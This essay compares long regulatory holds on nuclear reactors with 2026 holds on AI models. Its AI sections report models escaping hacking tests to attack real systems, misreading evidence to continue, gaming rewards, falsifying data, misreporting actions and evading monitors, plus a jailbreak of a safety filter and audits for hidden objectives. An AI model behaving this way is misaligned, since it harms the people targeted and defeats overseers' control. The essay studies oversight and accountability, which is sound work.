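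In the other main scandal, employees at Unit 2 manipulated the tests that measured how fast the reactor's cooling system was leaking. A cooling system normally leaks a little, but above a certain rate the owner has to fix the leak or shut the reactor down. According to Three Mile Island Alert's *Three Mile Island Falsified Reactor Coolant Leak Rates*, a grand jury found that the falsification went on from October 1978 until the day of the accident. In February 1984 Metropolitan Edison pleaded guilty to one criminal charge and no contest to six others.

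Investigators also found that the company had made inaccurate statements to the NRC after the accident, and the Labor Department found that an engineer on the Unit 2 cleanup had suffered retaliation for reporting safety problems. In a statement in the NRC's files, the Union of Concerned Scientists complained that such facts had emerged each time the agency was ready to allow a restart. It also argued that the NRC had never seriously considered refusing permission altogether.

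### Why a repair could not restore trust

An engineer can test a repaired steam generator without trusting the plant's owner. Doubt about the owner's honesty is a wider problem, because the NRC inspects only a small part of what happens at a plant and relies on the owner's records for the rest. If the owner may have falsified those records, they are poor evidence that anything else has been fixed.

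Good behavior during the hold was also weak evidence, since even a dishonest company would have behaved well while the restart depended on it. James Asselstine, the only NRC commissioner who voted against the restart, wrote that the company took significant action on the cheating only when the issue threatened to cause further delay. Good behavior from a suspect AI model would be weak evidence for the same reason if the model's clearance depended on it.

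The NRC's solution was to require different people. GPU Nuclear, a new company with the same parent, had replaced Metropolitan Edison as the operator. Of its 435 key employees, 235 had joined after the accident, and another 100 had worked elsewhere in the group. The training staff had grown from 7 to 55. The NRC also barred most of the people who had run Unit 2 from responsible jobs at Unit 1 unless it specifically approved them. The NRC's staff admitted that they would probably have opposed the restart if they had known about the misconduct during the original hearings, but they found the new company acceptable.

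Asselstine thought the NRC had dealt with each offense separately and never asked why the same organization kept committing them. Bringing in new managers was a good response to the problems with the old leak records, but some of the cleanup violations had happened under GPU Nuclear. He was right on that point, and the NRC was rather generous in finding that the company had "shown a determination to correct its errors."

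He wanted at least six months at 25% power, with NRC inspectors at the plant around the clock for a year. The commission instead required a gradual increase in power and closer supervision than usual, citing the plant's six years of idleness. The company estimated that each month without Unit 1 cost its customers $6.7 million, so six months at quarter power would have cost them about $30 million. That seems a reasonable price for watching a doubtful operator run the plant before allowing full power.

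Another commissioner, Frederick Bernthal, agreed that the plant was safe but wanted more hearings to restore public confidence. He also pointed out that no commissioner had seriously tried to close Oyster Creek, a New Jersey reactor under the same management. If the managers were too dishonest to run Unit 1, they were presumably too dishonest to run Oyster Creek as well. The NRC probably treated the two reactors differently because Unit 1 was already shut down and needed its approval to restart, while Oyster Creek could keep running unless the NRC intervened.

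The NRC approved the restart by four votes to one. Pennsylvania's governor and both its senators had asked it to wait, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Decision to restart reactor at Three Mile Island is symbolic win*. An appeals court blocked the restart while it considered the case, then ruled for the NRC. The court voted 10 to two against rehearing the case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Power Plant Restart OKd*. After the Supreme Court declined to intervene, operators started the reactor on October 3, 1985. They took three months to return it to full service, according to the Associated Press' *Reactor Successfully Shut Down in Test to Restart TMI Plant* (1986).

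That same month, two technicians bungled a test of a relief valve at the plant, the kind of valve that had stuck open in the Unit 2 accident. An NRC inspector later found the printed results in a wastebasket. The NRC had no immediate safety concern, according to a newspaper story reprinted in Three Mile Island Alert's *Island Updates* (1986). The inspector's discovery is some evidence that the extra supervision worked, but also that new managers had not solved every problem with records. Unit 1 then ran without a serious accident until 2019, when its owner closed it because it was losing money.

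### Fifteen restarts out of 54

Japan had 54 reactors before the Fukushima disaster. Utilities shut down the undamaged ones, mostly for routine inspections, and could not get permission to start them again. The government created a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, in 2012, and the authority announced much stricter standards in June 2013. Each utility then had to apply for a review and show that its reactor met them. The first to restart under the new rules was Sendai 1 in August 2015, four years and five months after the disaster. (Two reactors at Ohi had run for about a year from July 2012, before the standards existed.)

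*Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that only 15 of Japan's 54 reactors had restarted by June 2026. Calculating a typical wait from those 15 alone would be badly misleading. Even excluding the six reactors at the wrecked Fukushima Daiichi plant, fewer than a third restarted within 15 years, so the median wait is either longer than 15 years or endless. Owners have retired many of the reactors that haven't restarted, some because they were too old to be worth upgrading.

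Some owners are still working on safety upgrades. At Tokai 2, northeast of Tokyo, builders found gaps in the concrete foundations of a new seawall in 2023, and the design had to change. In October 2026 the owner postponed the end of its safety work from December 2026 to February 2029, according to the news site 日本時事新聞's *東海第二原発の安全対策工事、終了を2029年2月に延期 防潮堤の設計変更で2年2か月遅れ* (2026). By February 2029 the reactor will have been off for almost 18 years.

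### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa: approved in 2017, running in 2026

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, in Niigata prefecture, is the world's largest nuclear plant by capacity. Its owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), also ran Fukushima Daiichi. TEPCO added filtered vents, which release pressure while trapping much of the radioactive material, and devices to prevent hydrogen explosions like those at Fukushima. The regulator approved the new safety design for Units 6 and 7 in December 2017, but Unit 6 did not restart until January 2026. About eight of its nearly 14 years offline came after the approval.

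One reason was security. In 2020 an employee got into the control room with a colleague's pass, and the regulator later learned that equipment for detecting intruders had not been working properly. In April 2021 the regulator barred TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, which made a restart impossible, and kept the ban for 32 months. As at Three Mile Island, better equipment could not show whether the company would follow its own rules.

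TEPCO also needed Niigata's agreement, by custom rather than by law. Niigata's reluctance was understandable, because its people would suffer most from an accident while the plant's electricity goes mainly to the Tokyo area. Pennsylvanians had much less influence. In a non-binding referendum in May 1982, most voters in three counties around Three Mile Island opposed a restart, and the NRC replied that Congress required it to decide on its own expert judgment.

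Niigata agreed to the restart in late 2025 after confirming seven points with the national government, including better evacuation routes. Almost a year later, none of the planned work at 88 places on those routes was complete, according to 日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発の再稼働で新潟県が確認した7項目、国が進捗を報告 避難路88か所は完了なし* (2026). Work had started on 24 of about 50 planned shelters. Niigata had presumably expected this work to take years, but it lost most of its bargaining power when the reactor started. It could have asked for the most important roads to be ready before the restart.

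Unit 7 is still off. In November 2026 TEPCO postponed its restart after finding a construction problem (Paraskova, 2026, *Japan's Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart*). The delay will be more than a year because TEPCO is behind schedule on a facility that would help control the reactor after a terrorist attack, according to the Turkish news site Haberler (2026, *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek*).

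### Tsuruga 2: a fault nobody could rule out

The 2013 standards forbid reactor buildings above an active fault, a crack in the rock that may move again. The regulator first checks whether a fault has moved in roughly the past 120,000 years. Geologists can sometimes rule this out by finding a layer of soil or rock older than that which lies unbroken across the fault. If they find no such layer, or can't date it, the answer may stay uncertain.

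Expert panels concluded in 2013 and 2015 that an active fault ran under the Tsuruga 2 reactor, on Japan's west coast. The owner, Japan Atomic Power Company, disagreed and applied for a restart review in November 2015, according to World Nuclear News' *Tsuruga 2 non-compliant with safety standards, regulator rules*. The review stopped for two years because of problems with the company's documents, S&P Global (2024) reported. The company had rewritten descriptions of rock samples, which made its evidence about the fault harder to trust.

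In July 2024 the review team concluded that it could not rule out that a nearby fault, known as K, had moved within the past 120,000 years, according to a summary by JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association. The team also could not rule out that K connected to a zone of crushed rock directly below the reactor. The regulator formally refused the restart on November 13, 2024. It was the first refusal under the new standards, according to the Associated Press' *Japan's Nuclear Watchdog Disqualifies a Reactor for the First Time*.

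According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Japan's nuclear regulator rejects Tsuruga NPP restart over seismic safety concerns*, the company still believed the fault would not move, and its president said it would do more research and was not thinking of scrapping the reactor. So the refusal may not be final, but the company cannot repair a geological fault or move the reactor away from it, and can only look for better evidence, which may not exist.

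### Who has to prove what

Suppose geologists agree that a fault under a reactor has a 20% chance of being active. The reactor runs if the regulator has to show that the fault is probably active, but stays off if the owner has to show that it almost certainly isn't. With the same evidence, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof and how strong the proof has to be.

The owner had the burden of proof at both Three Mile Island and Tsuruga, but the NRC required much less proof than the Japanese regulator. It wanted reasonable assurance rather than certainty, and it held that the law obliged it to lift the order once the owner had adequately answered the concerns behind it. When it lifted the order, it was still unresolved whether the parent company's president had misled a congressman about the accident, but the NRC decided that this did not affect the safe operation of Unit 1. Unit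 1 might never have restarted under the Japanese standard, which required ruling a danger out, because nobody could rule out that some of its staff were still dishonest.

There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the owner, which has the records, can pay for the tests, and profits from a restart. If the regulator had to prove danger, the owner would do better by not investigating. Owners can sometimes meet this burden, despite the usual objection that nobody can prove a negative. At North Anna, Dominion showed by inspection that the earthquake had not damaged anything important, and it received permission to restart in 80 days. The burden becomes extremely hard to meet only where no available test can settle the question.

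Whether Japan's standard is too strict depends partly on how often the fault moves. A fault that moves once in 120,000 years has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of moving during 40 years of operation, and a movement would not necessarily cause a meltdown. That risk is small, but not negligible for a disaster that could force whole towns to evacuate. An active fault may also move far more often, and at Tsuruga nobody knows the rate. The refusal was reasonable, especially since the company had damaged its credibility. A regulator could still improve on a simple yes or no by asking how likely the fault is to move and how badly a movement would damage the reactor.

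### Were the long holds worth it?

The best argument for the hold at Three Mile Island is that, on the original schedule, Unit 1 could have restarted in 1980, before the NRC knew about the cheating and while it still knew little about the falsified leak tests. Japan's long reviews likewise gave the regulator time to discover TEPCO's lax security and Japan Atomic Power's rewritten records. A quick release would have let companies restart reactors they were not ready to run.

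But the hold was only partly responsible for these discoveries. Much of the evidence about Three Mile Island came from a former operator, a criminal investigation and a lawsuit between the owner and the reactor's manufacturer, and it could have emerged with Unit 1 running. At $6.7 million a month, the 75 months from the NRC's order to the restart would have cost customers about $500 million. That figure is very rough because fuel prices changed and the steam generators would have kept the reactor off for part of that time anyway. The owner also said that further delay would limit what it could spend on cleaning up Unit 2, the more dangerous reactor.

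Japan's reactor shutdown probably led to deaths. Utilities replaced most of the lost nuclear power with imported gas, coal and oil, and electricity prices rose. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated that people responded by using less energy, and that this caused at least 1,280 extra deaths in cold weather between 2011 and 2014. They studied only 21 cities, with 28% of the population, and did not count deaths from air pollution. They concluded that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident.

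That comparison isn't quite the right one, because the hold was meant to prevent another accident. Japan's reactors had run for a total of roughly 1,500 years with one such disaster, Fukushima. At that rate, running the other 48 reactors for four more years would have carried about a 12% chance of another. The hold would then have saved lives on balance only if a second disaster would have killed more than 10,000 people. Officials in Fukushima prefecture attribute a little over 2,000 deaths to the evacuation and its aftermath, and few if any people there have died from radiation.

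These figures suggest that keeping almost every reactor off for four years caused more deaths than it prevented. They rest on a single disaster, though, and count only deaths. About 160,000 people fled Fukushima, and some areas are still unlivable. The government could also have prevented some of the cold-weather deaths by subsidizing heating. Even so, it would have been better to stop all the reactors for a few months, check them for the weaknesses Fukushima had exposed, and let the safest ones run while their owners made the larger improvements.

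Japan has recently moved in that direction. Utilities used to have five years from the approval of their construction plans to finish their anti-terrorism facilities. In August 2026 the regulator said it would count the five years from the start of operation instead, according to the Thai news site RYT9. Under the old rule, Onagawa 2, in the northeast, would have had to shut down in December because its facility was unfinished. The extension avoids another expensive hold over a fairly remote danger, but if the regulator keeps extending deadlines to keep reactors running, utilities will have little reason to meet them.

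## Holds on AI models in 2026

Most of Japan's undamaged reactors stayed off for years after Fukushima. In June 2026 the US government cleared two suspended AI models after 18 days, and that September OpenAI cleared one of its own models after 25 days. The government's hold was about customers misusing a model, while OpenAI was also worried about what its model might do without permission. Later in September another OpenAI model did badly on alignment tests, and the company never released it.

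OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their training. A pause in training is more like the FAA's limit on Boeing's production than a grounding, because customers can keep using the models they already have.

| Hold | Began | Ended | Length | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | June 12 | June 30 | 18 days | US government |
| Some training of the newest models (OpenAI) | After a July security incident | By August 18 | 2 weeks | OpenAI |
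| One large training run (OpenAI) | After the same incident | August 28 | More than 2 weeks | OpenAI |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | August 7 | September 1 | 25 days | OpenAI |
| Higher-risk training (Anthropic) | After incidents reported from July 30 | Mostly by August 31 | Several weeks | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | September 28 | Never released | None | – |

### Eighteen days for a better filter

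Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had strict filters to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and only a small group of trusted organizations could use it for defensive security work.

Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted on a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's filters. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them.

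Anthropic replied that this was routine work for an AI model. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the report, but outsiders could check this claim fairly easily because some of those models belonged to its competitors. The government may still have had a reason to act. Only Fable 5's filters kept the public from using the much greater hacking skills of Mythos 5, and one small hole in the filters might have meant there were bigger ones.

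Anthropic's remedy was a new classifier, a small AI system that recognizes and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests than before. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing center in the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong.

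The government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 became available to the public again the next day, 19 days after the order. Mythos 5 became available again only to American organizations that the government had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

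The FAA also took 18 days to release the 737 MAX 9. In both cases, everybody knew from the start what had gone wrong, and the people responsible could test the remedy directly. Anthropic only had to try the known technique against the new filter and count how often it got through. Nobody suspected the model of pursuing its own aims. It had done what a user asked, and the filter had failed to stop it. The 18 days are therefore poor evidence of how long it takes to clear a model of misalignment.

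The 99% figure also covers just one technique. Anthropic thinks that probably no model can be made proof against every such trick. It has begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which would rate a trick by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. An agreed scale would have been useful in June, when no standard existed for how bad a trick had to be to justify a hold.

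### Up to 30 days' early access

Ten days before it stopped Fable 5, the government had announced a gentler approach. An executive order of June 2 called for a voluntary framework under which federal officials could examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to 30 days before release.

The framework was unfinished when the government released Fable 5. In early August, officials briefed selected companies on it, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. The companies still didn't know how long a review would take, who would have access to their models or what the government hoped to learn.

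Under the June order, the government has at most 30 days to review an AI model. Unlike the FDA's 30-day review of a new drug, this review is optional for companies.

A developer may not feel free to decline a government request to limit a model. On June 26 OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would temporarily limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the government had approved. Anthropic had lost its two newest models overnight two weeks earlier, which gave OpenAI good reason to agree. After the hold on its models ended, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to models that are a real advance in areas relevant to national security. It also promised staff to work alongside the government's testers and a chance for the government to test new safeguards independently.

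The framework is about national security, so a model that is harmless by that standard can still misreport its work to users. But the two kinds of danger overlap when a model is good at hacking, because it might then cause serious damage without a malicious user. OpenAI had to deal with both kinds in its next hold.

### What OpenAI stopped

In July several OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test of their hacking skills and got into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A month later, Forlini (2026) reported OpenAI's response in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Redwood Research, one of the outside groups OpenAI brought in, concluded that the models had been trying to get a better test score and were not pursuing a longer-term scheme.

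According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused research in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and it sometimes learns to do so by cheating. Shepparton News reported that OpenAI didn't answer questions about when the two weeks began.

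On August 7 the company said it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model not involved in the July incident, had reached what OpenAI calls a critical level of hacking ability. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI slowed Astra's development, as its own safety rules required, and voluntarily told the White House that the release would be late.

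OpenAI's release conditions included stronger isolation for running code written by its models, networks on which a single failure would not open a path to the internet, and monitoring of all Astra's tool use. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

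The company also wanted "more evidence of alignment" before it restarted its largest planned training run. That condition is much vaguer than a requirement that a network be closed, which an engineer can check. In its August statement, OpenAI set no score that a model had to reach, and it was up to the company itself to decide how much evidence was enough.

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the critical level, and judged that its safeguards were now good enough for release. GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3, with tighter limits on who could use its most advanced hacking abilities. The suspicion behind the hold was correct, but OpenAI released the model anyway because it trusted the new safeguards. Boeing had argued much the same for the 787's steel battery enclosure.

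### From 56% to none

OpenAI's most striking evidence came from a test based on the July incident. Its staff took the hardest tasks from a set of hacking exercises and planted an extra target in the surrounding computer systems, which the model was not supposed to enter. Attacking that target was much easier than solving the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

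OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its technical report on the model's safety, cautions that the test is limited evidence about other situations because it involved only two planted targets and one unusual kind of task. Astra's training had penalized cheating in general, but OpenAI said it had not built training exercises to match this test. If it had, Astra could have passed without being any safer elsewhere.

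Astra also did better than Sol on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, but it still misbehaved in some runs. When a workplace system refused access, Sol looked for a way around the refusal in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' past programming tasks with each model, and its monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra's rate, about 630 flags per million tasks, is low for one user but would produce many flags in a widely used product.

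Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In one exercise, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehavior substantial evidence either way, because the testing time was so short and Astra often noticed that it was being tested.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses another weakness. One of the company's main ways of catching misbehavior is to read the reasoning a model writes as it works. Astra's written reasoning revealed less than Sol's, and when testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The company said it took the trend seriously but relied mainly on Astra's better behavior. That argument is somewhat uncomfortable because the evidence of better behavior comes partly from the same monitors.

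### A British test with the opposite result

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, based a different test on recent incidents. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation that appeared to have internet access, without telling it whether it could use the internet. Astra went outside the exercise and attacked other targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). It often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500 runs.

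OpenAI knew about these results when it released Astra, because it included them in the system card. In a fuller report published on September 28, AISI found that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). Both tests were meant to measure whether a model stays within its task, but Astra did much better than its predecessor on OpenAI's test and worse on AISI's.

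The two results are compatible because the tests involved different kinds of boundary. OpenAI's test had forbidden targets within the testing equipment, while the targets in AISI's test were on a simulated internet that nobody had clearly forbidden. A model can easily get better at respecting one kind of boundary and worse at respecting another, so a test based on the last accident mostly shows whether that accident would happen again.

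AISI's result may overstate the problem. Astra often reasoned, correctly, that it was in a simulation, and it might have behaved better if it had thought the targets were real. AISI's Robert Kirk answered that the model's reasoning was uncertain and that it had also attacked targets it described as real. The drop from 60 runs to two suggests that clear instructions prevent most of the problem. But people often give incomplete instructions and depend on the model to work out the limits.

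Twenty-five days was enough time to build the protections but not to determine how Astra behaves when its instructions have gaps. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the model came out. None of this shows that OpenAI was wrong to release Astra, which launched with monitoring that can stop a task.

### The fault that the June hold missed

Less than four weeks after the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 release, AISI ran into a more serious problem. From July 25 to 28, it was testing the hacking skills of several AI agents, deliberately giving them internet access and switching off some of their safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. Willison, quoting the technical paper, reports 19 such actions in 122 attempts. Seventeen of the 19 involved Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps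 Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Investigators found no real-world harm.

On July 30 Anthropic reported three incidents of its own, and it later found a fourth. In each, a Claude model gained unauthorized access to real systems during a hacking test in which someone had mistakenly left an internet connection open. The worst incident again involved Mythos 5. Anthropic admitted its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

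The June review could hardly have caught this, because it covered only whether outsiders could get past Fable 5's filters. The FAA's review of the MD-11's pylons was similarly narrow. But Anthropic found that Fable 5's filters would have blocked its three main incidents, so they would also have given some protection against a fault nobody was looking for.

Working out what had happened took much longer than fixing the filter. Anthropic first called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation, but it later decided that this explanation was too generous. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and varied the evidence that the systems were real. Stronger evidence hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the proof was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model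 had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it carry on.

Anthropic also had to widen its search for other incidents. Its first search covered about 141,000 records of model activity and omitted some that should have been included. After finding the fourth incident among the omitted records, the company searched about 481 million. It never identified a single root cause for the biased reasoning. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate for an initial eight weeks, more than twice as long as the hold on Astra, and Anthropic said it could have as much time as it needed.

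The misalignment was serious but fairly narrow. The models were trying to finish the exercises they were given, and Anthropic found no sign that they hid their actions or had goals beyond the task. Agent-4 in *AI 2027* deliberately deceives its developers, and that kind of deception would presumably be harder to establish.

In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, still did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic was unsure how worrying the 30% is, because these two models acted only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated.

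### Pausing the training but not the model

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. It used the time to build a system that monitors for attempts to break out of a training or test environment, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By August 31 most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk exercises were still awaiting human review.

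The company had already made a longer stop in April, when it froze all changes to its training exercises for about a month because it was producing new ones faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the exercises in use for problems such as rewarding a model for cheating, and returned them to use only after fixing them.

Anthropic suspects that faulty exercises are an important cause of misalignment, and tested this by training a model on 80 of them. That model became willing to break out of its simulated environment and attack other simulated systems to get a better score. Anthropic's ordinary models did not go nearly as far in the same simulations. The test is good evidence that faulty exercises can produce such behavior, but weaker evidence that they did so in Mythos 5.

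Mythos 5 itself was still in use at the end of August, when Anthropic was writing safety practices for the partners who had it. Their version runs without the usual hacking filters. The model went off the market in June because of a minor flaw in the filters of its public version, but it stayed available in August after AISI and Anthropic had found a much worse problem in the model.

Anthropic argued that the misbehavior is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. That defense is reasonable for Fable 5 but less convincing for Mythos 5, whose users work in security and may well ask it to test an attack. Suspending Mythos 5 for a few weeks would have been safer, though its users would have lost a tool for finding flaws before attackers do.

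### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within its authorized task and whether it accurately reported what it had done. These faults are worse together, because a model that exceeds its instructions is harder to catch if it also misreports its actions.

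This was the clearest case in 2026 of a company stopping a model over misalignment alone. Jackson connected it with OpenAI's other recent pauses in development, including a training halt that the Guardian had reported the day before. The decision must have been expensive, since OpenAI announced it one day before its annual developer event.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, about seven weeks later. The hold could be counted as seven weeks or as permanent, depending on how much the two models have in common. OpenAI had said it would keep building on the same base model, the product of the first and largest stage of training, while it worked on the failings that stopped the release. If GPT-6.2 Astra came from that base, it is closer to a repaired GPT-6.1 than to a new model.

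Keeping the base makes sense if the fault came from later training. Anthropic did something similar in February, when a model in training had learned to game its rewards. The company discarded three days of work and resumed from a version that did not yet do this. But a developer may not know whether later training caused the fault. When Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, it found examples during reinforcement learning, but they didn't become more common as the training went on.

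In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promoted the new model mainly for professional work at a lower cost. Early testers complained that it got stuck in loops and stopped before finishing tasks. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that the company thought some of them had missed last-minute improvements. Late changes may well have improved the model, but they make any safety test of an earlier version somewhat weaker evidence about the released one. By early December customers had used GPT-6.2 Astra for less than three weeks, too short a time to tell whether OpenAI had fixed GPT-6.1's faults.

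### Should companies judge their own holds?

Jackson thought OpenAI was right to drop GPT-6.1 Astra but should not have been the one to decide. A company loses customers when it delays a model, and some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI had also repeatedly failed to contain its models, and when its agents got into Australian government medical data, it apparently didn't tell officials for weeks. Even if OpenAI keeps deciding well, a rival further behind may be less careful.

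Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, made a related complaint about the summer's pauses. He told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

Others defended the company. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the August pause a positive sign and a possible guide for handling later safety concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, considered the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models and said more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without it. If he is right, companies also have a commercial reason to be careful, because those researchers are hard to replace.

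The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, a month later, supports the defenders, because OpenAI gave up a nearly finished product without a regulator ordering it to. But it shows only that a company can decide well, which Jackson had already granted. A better objection to his argument is that governments make mistakes too. If Anthropic's tests were right, the June order stopped Fable 5 for something older models could also do. A regulator with the power to stop models but too few experts might hold safe models for months and release dangerous ones.

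The companies want common rules. In February Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to pause if its models outgrew its ability to control them, arguing that the world could be less safe if one developer stopped while others carried on. After the summer's incidents, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow the most advanced AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours. Some lawmakers have called for stronger measures, and an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office discusses a proposed AI Kill Switch Act.

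Jackson has the better argument. Anthropic's own checks missed the misalignment in Mythos 5, and AISI's test exposed a weakness in Astra that OpenAI's best-known test did not. An outside judge wouldn't have to do all the testing itself. Boeing did nearly all the testing for the 737 MAX, but the FAA could demand more evidence and refuse to release the aircraft. AISI has no comparable power over an American model and no assured access to one. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 only weeks after AISI had reported on its predecessor, and AISI had not been able to test the new model before release.

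## What makes an AI model quicker or slower to clear than an aircraft, a drug or a reactor

When AISI gets access to a model, it can test it far more often than a regulator can test an aircraft. It put GPT-6 Astra through about 1,000 simulated hacking exercises. The 737 MAX's certification flights took three days, but Boeing and the FAA spent more than 15 months getting to them. So a shortage of tests is unlikely to prolong a hold on an AI model. Deciding what a good result means is harder than running the tests, because nobody fully understands how misalignment arises, and a model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested.

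### Where AI models have the advantage

A developer can copy a suspect model exactly, test thousands of copies at once, and rerun a single moment repeatedly. To understand the Mythos 5 incidents, Anthropic restarted the model partway through and changed the evidence available to it. Investigators of the UPS crash in Louisville could not repeat the takeoff with a new bearing to see whether the engine stayed on.

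Testers can also give a model the chance to do something terrible without endangering anyone. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), other language models simulated the whole exercise, so Astra's attacks reached nobody.

The records of what an AI model did are usually better too. A developer can save every instruction a model receives and every action it takes, whereas nobody at Boeing recorded opening the MAX 9's door plug. Somebody still has to search them properly, and Anthropic's first search missed an incident.

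Clearing an AI model also requires no manufacturing. Each stored MAX needed about 900 hours of work, and Southern California Edison would have waited years for new steam generators. By contrast, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after giving up on GPT-6.1.

Faster engineering shortens only part of a hold. On the 737 MAX, getting the finished repair accepted took about 97 days. If Boeing had done the design and testing ten times faster, the grounding would still have lasted about five months. An AI hold could skip some of the acceptance stage, since there are no pilots to retrain, but outside reviewers would still need time to read and debate the evidence.

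### Searching for a planted objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, provides the best-known evidence that people can uncover hidden misalignment quickly. The researchers gave a model a secret aim and asked four teams to find it.

The aim concerned reward models, the automatic graders that score a model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues first trained their model on invented documents about mistakes these graders make. They then rewarded it for exploiting some of those mistakes. The model began to do whatever it had learned would earn high scores, including things the researchers had never rewarded. Finally, the researchers trained it to conceal this aim.

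The four teams had up to three days to find the model's aim, and they did not know how the model had acquired it. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read the replies, did not.

This is encouraging, but it shows only that investigators with full access can find one particular fault. The teams also knew there was something to find, and the organizers could tell them when they had found it, which nobody can do for a real suspect model.

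Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in *AuditBench*, with an AI investigator in place of the human teams. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering everyone or subtly favoring Russia's interests when discussing policy. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. The attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

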